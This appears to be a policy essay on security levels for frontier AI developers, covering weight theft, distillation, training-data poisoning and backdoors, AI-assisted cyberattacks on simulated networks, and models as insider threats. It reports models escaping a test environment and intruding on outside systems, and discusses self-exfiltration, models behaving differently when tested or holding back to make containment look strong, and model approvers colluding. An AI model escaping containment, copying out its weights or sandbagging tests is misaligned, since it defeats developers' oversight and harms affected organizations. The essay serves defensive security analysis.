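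According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations," which hid where the requests came from. If a provider blocked one route, their systems automatically switched to another. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports a separate claim by Anthropic that three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. A per-account limit would therefore catch little unless the developer also noticed the accounts were working together.

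China rejects the accusations. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington called the American focus on distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

The agencies' account details which models each company used, but some of it is hard to reconcile. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, even though GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the broader accusation, but it makes it harder to tell how much the original R1 relied on distillation.

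It is also hard to separate what these companies copied from what they invented. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. They attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, and they count distillation from reasoning models as one of them.

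Developers can look for accounts that run nonstop, or new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest providers then vary their answers, show less of the model's reasoning, or quietly switch suspected offenders to a less capable model. This could make the data less useful for training, but a customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why.

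Distillation also shortens the delay that weight security provides, because a rival can train its own model on a developer's model's answers and reproduce many of its abilities. The developer can largely prevent this by keeping the model internal, but not while it sells access to the public.

### Altering a model without stealing it

A saboteur can need to put much less data into a developer's systems than the terabytes a thief has to take out. The saboteur might change the weights directly or plant misleading examples in the training data, much of which developers may collect from the public web.

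Tampering with a model can be hard to undo. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to put security flaws in the code it wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior, which suggests that a developer can't rely on later training to repair a model that someone has tampered with. The experiment doesn't show that an outsider could have planted the behavior, because the researchers controlled the training themselves.

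Detection depends on when the tampering happened. When training ends, a developer can record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. If the hash later fails to match, the developer can go back to a clean copy. But if someone poisoned the training data, the hash will come from an already compromised model, and there may be no clean copy.

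Some of RAND's measures for protecting weights also hinder saboteurs. At SL3, for instance, two people have to approve changes to sensitive code. A developer at SL4 is therefore probably harder to sabotage than one at SL1, though outsiders can't tell from its level how much harder.

Other measures protect secrecy but reduce availability. Backups help a developer recover from sabotage, but each one gives a thief another copy to steal. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no way to recover lost encryption keys, so an attacker who destroyed the keys could make the weights permanently unusable.

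### Using a model without permission

An intruder can also use a model on the developer's own computers without copying or changing it, as the unauthorized users of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Criminals who hijack access to models and resell it don't need the weights either. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has warned, according to CNN, that hackers are increasingly targeting AI assets, from model weights to companies' cloud computing allowances.

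Unauthorized use is usually less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer keeps its filters in place and can end the access once it notices. But brief access may be enough for some purposes. A model that is good at finding software flaws might find several in an afternoon, and the intruder would still know about them after losing access. Access to an internal version without the usual safeguards would be worse.

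If a developer releases a model only to selected customers because it is dangerous, the restriction works only if those customers and their contractors protect their accounts. Outsiders couldn't tell from a high weight security level whether those accounts are protected.

### One ladder for everything, or one for each asset

The SL5 Standard covers much more than RAND's original SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to protect four kinds of asset:

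- models that the developer designates as needing SL5
- research and software that could help someone build comparable models
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor
- outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation or to work out how the model was made

The SL5 Standard aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of algorithmic secrets and other assets besides weights. A developer could therefore meet RAND's SL5 goal for weights without meeting the SL5 Standard, even though both use the name SL5.

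The standard can cover outputs because it is meant for a network with no outside connection. It is much less useful to a company that sells its model's answers. Even inside the network, it reserves the strictest isolation for the Weight Enclaves, so a single standard can still protect some assets more than others.

These assets need different protection partly because attackers gain different things from them:

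| What the attacker does | What the attacker gains | Can the developer undo it? | Examples of useful defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals weights | The model itself | No | Fewer people with access; limits on outgoing data |
| Steals an insight | A better way to build or run models | No | Compartments; careful vetting of staff |
| Distills the model | A different model with some of the same abilities | No, but it can block further requests | Identity checks; monitoring across accounts |
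| Tampers with the model | Influence over how it behaves | Sometimes, if it notices and has a clean copy | Screening of data; approval by two people |
| Uses the model without permission | Answers, for as long as access lasts | It can end the access but not take back the answers | Account security; checks on contractors |

The best argument for a single grade covering all assets is that attackers can choose the easiest route. If a state can gain similar capabilities by stealing a training method, a developer's WSL4 rating misleads people about how far behind the state will remain. An overall grade based on the worst-protected asset would make this clear, and the public would have only one number to understand.

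But that grade would hide important differences. A developer at WSL4 and ISL2 would get the same overall grade as one at level 2 on both ladders, although it would be much better at keeping a dangerous model from terrorists. It would also get no credit for improving its weight security until it had improved everything else. If distillation counted, a company that sold public access to its model might never get a high grade, however well it guarded the weights.

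RAND's approach of using the same attackers for separate ladders seems better. It could be extended to integrity, for example by asking whether an OC3 group could alter a model without the developer noticing. Extending it to distillation would be harder, because the attacker can use ordinary customer accounts. A more useful measure for distillation might be how much of a model's ability a rival could copy before the developer stopped the copying.

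Separate grades let companies advertise their best one and leave out the rest. A regulator worried about a rival state catching up should therefore ask for the security level of a developer's algorithmic insights as well as its weights, because the lower of the two may determine how long the developer's lead lasts.

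## Attackers who use AI, and models as attackers

RAND uses resources to define the outsiders that SL3 should stop: ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. Those figures are fixed, but such a team can do more as its tools improve. A developer that reaches SL3 could therefore fall below it later without changing anything.

In 2024, RAND asked its experts to score the "current feasibility" of each attack and warned that some scores might change substantially over time. It also expected new tools to make existing attacks available to more people. When that happens, defensive measures can move to a lower security level. For example, precautions against side-channel attacks start at SL4 but would belong at SL3 if better tools gave criminal gangs a 25 percent chance of success.

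RAND was still using its five attacker categories in July 2026, but whether it has changed the scores is less clear. Its summary of the SL3 control list from August 2026 doesn't mention revising the categories or the scores. The list covers more attacks than the 2024 scores imply, but the summary doesn't explain why, so the wider coverage isn't evidence that AI has made gangs stronger.

### Tests on simulated networks

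Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

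An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished them in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished them in three. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the difference. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

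AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. It tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the first rate and about 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limits well.

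Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, disputes that there was a sudden jump, pointing to steady progress in software engineering and in finding unknown flaws. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI developers support. He and AISI use different measures, so both could be right. Even a steady trend would make a fixed list of defenses go out of date.

The Last Ones is limited as a guide to weight theft because nobody defends its network. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, has modern protections, and contains no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published in December. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed. GPT-5.6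 Sol, the best model on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about 15 hours.

Zero Energy is still easier to break into than a well-run developer's network. It had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, whereas RAND expects staff on call at all hours even at SL2. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also only had to get administrative control, not copy terabytes of data undetected. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

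### A stronger OC2 attacker, or an OC3 attacker?

An OC2 attacker is one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. That budget would pay for 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Those runs might put the attacker in the same class as a gang of ten, depending on what the models add to the attacker's own abilities.

A capable person with several weeks already has time for a 20-hour job like The Last Ones, so a model that finishes it mostly saves her time and effort and lets her attack more targets. An amateur with little expertise gains more, because she may be able to complete an attack that she couldn't have carried out without the model. The clearest move up a category may therefore be from OC1 to OC2.

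Zero Energy is better evidence that a lone attacker could approach OC3, at least on computer networks. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges. But a gang has advantages that a model can't give a lone hacker, such as $1 million to bribe an engineer.

The cheapest powerful models may also refuse to help her. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, but a customer would have to get around those safeguards or use an open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, anyone could have a model that does as well as the Astra models on Zero Energy by the middle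 of 2027.

Results for individual open models are consistent with a short delay, though they vary. In The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It couldn't take full control through any of 41 flaws in Chrome's software, while the US models did so for 20. A newer Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, seems much closer to the US models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Mythos. Anthropic ran that test, and it competes with GLM's developer and favors more regulation, so an independent repeat would be useful.

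Criminals already use AI to prepare attacks. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google report about criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a zero-day. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to help develop the exploit. Meserole adds that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents in their operations, so the stronger attackers are improving too.

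RAND's definitions don't settle how to classify an attacker who uses AI. If OC2 means whatever one capable person can do with $10,000 today, the attacker stays in OC2 and SL2 becomes harder to reach. If OC3 means what ten professionals could do in 2024, some individuals with AI now belong in OC3. Under that second definition, a developer with unchanged defenses could keep its SL2 rating, but SL2 would stop fewer of its likely attackers. The definition based on today's resources fits RAND's method better, since RAND lists people, time and money and scores what attackers can currently do with them. But two developers with identical security could report different levels if they chose different definitions.

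### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, write and test repairs, and sort security alerts. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its staff used AI to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, writes that this took hours instead of days. The staff had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and, as he discloses, has a commercial interest in easier access to AI.

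Frontier developers are better placed than Hugging Face was. They can use their newest models before anyone else has them and turn off the safeguards that get in the way. This could more than offset attackers' gains if the developers also fix what the models find. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) similarly argues that, for older software, AI is shortening the time attackers need but can also help defenders if policymakers organize the work.

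Some of RAND's measures will go out of date faster than others. At SL3 a developer has two to seven days to install critical updates. If attackers can use AI to exploit a newly announced flaw within hours, a developer could meet that deadline and still lose its weights. A cable that can carry only a few kilobytes per second limits how fast any attacker can send data through it, however skilled they are. Hardware limits should therefore stay useful longer than deadlines and lists of known attacks, although a skilled attacker may find a way around the cable.

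### When the insider is the model

OpenAI confirmed that its own models were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, having escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their cyber capabilities. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and reported three cases in which models had reached outside systems. Two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed. Ondrejka doesn't report that any model copied its own weights, but the incidents show that developers' test environments didn't reliably contain the models.

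Researchers call it self-exfiltration when a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Google DeepMind relies on its security levels to help prevent this. It acknowledges in a footnote that RAND's framework wasn't specifically designed for this purpose, but calls it the most useful reference available. Thiergart and colleagues describe models that might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat." They think defenses against states cover much of this threat, and they leave measures specific to models for later versions of the SL5 Standard.

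Many defenses against human spies also work against models. A limit on outgoing data, for example, slows both equally. The SL5 Standard also calls for AI models' research experiments to run in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, which keeps the experiments' code away from the weights.

Several of RAND's defenses against insiders assume that the insider is a person. RAND relies heavily on reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, but a developer can't cut off a model in the same way, because its weights have to be on the machines that run it. A model that only receives and returns text can't open the weight file, but one that manages servers or runs training jobs might have tools that can, so the developer has to restrict those tools.

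Vetting is also hard to apply to models. An investigator can check an engineer's debts and foreign contacts, and fear of prison may deter the engineer. The closest equivalent for a model is testing its behavior, but the model may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

Requiring two approvals also helps less if models give them. Suppose each of two employees has a 2 percent chance of being someone who would help steal the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both would help is 0.04 percent. If two copies of one model approve instead, and the model has the same 2 percent chance, then if one copy would help, the other probably would too, so the risk is close to 2 percent, or about 50 times as high. Using different models would help only if they didn't share a fault, so the developer should keep at least one human approver.

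A model may also be better than a person at finding weaknesses in the rules. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips don't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to get data out. An employee might try a few combinations, while many copies of a model could search continuously for one that works. RAND's attacker categories don't measure this ability well, because they are based on staff and money, and a model inside the company would be using the developer's own computers.

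The biggest difficulty is that RAND's ladder rates the protection separately from the model, but when the model is the attacker, its abilities determine whether the protection works. The same servers might contain one model but not its successor, so a claim about self-exfiltration means little unless the developer says which model it tested.

### Dating the levels, revising them, or adding a scale

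The easiest change would be to date each claim. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars in Europe, dates its star ratings because it keeps making the tests harder. A developer could similarly report "SL3, 2024 benchmark, last tested in May 2026." This would take almost no effort and would help readers notice old claims, but they still wouldn't know whether a gang could break in now.

To answer that question, RAND or a government agency would have to revise the benchmarks regularly. Google already reviews its own framework at least once a year. A public list of measures with a fixed revision date would let outsiders check every developer against the same current requirements.

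AISI's estimates suggest the revisions should be frequent. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks models can complete become about 34 times as long in two years. Attacks may not become more effective at the same rate, but two years is probably too long to leave software defenses unrevised. Rules for buildings and chips need to stay stable for longer, because developers take years to act on them. Each revision should also specify which AI models the attackers can use. For example, it could give an OC2 attacker the best open-weight model available that month.

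Models as attackers probably need a separate scale. It could grade a system by the most capable model the system could probably keep from escaping, and set its own rules for tools, monitoring and approvals. Developers could test this more directly than defenses against foreign spies, because the attacker runs in their own data center and they can have it try to escape as often as they like. RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes a simple version of this test, with software that keeps trying to copy itself out. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model, and a model that held back could make weak containment look strong. The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models got out during an evaluation, so developers should run escape tests on a network with no outside connection.
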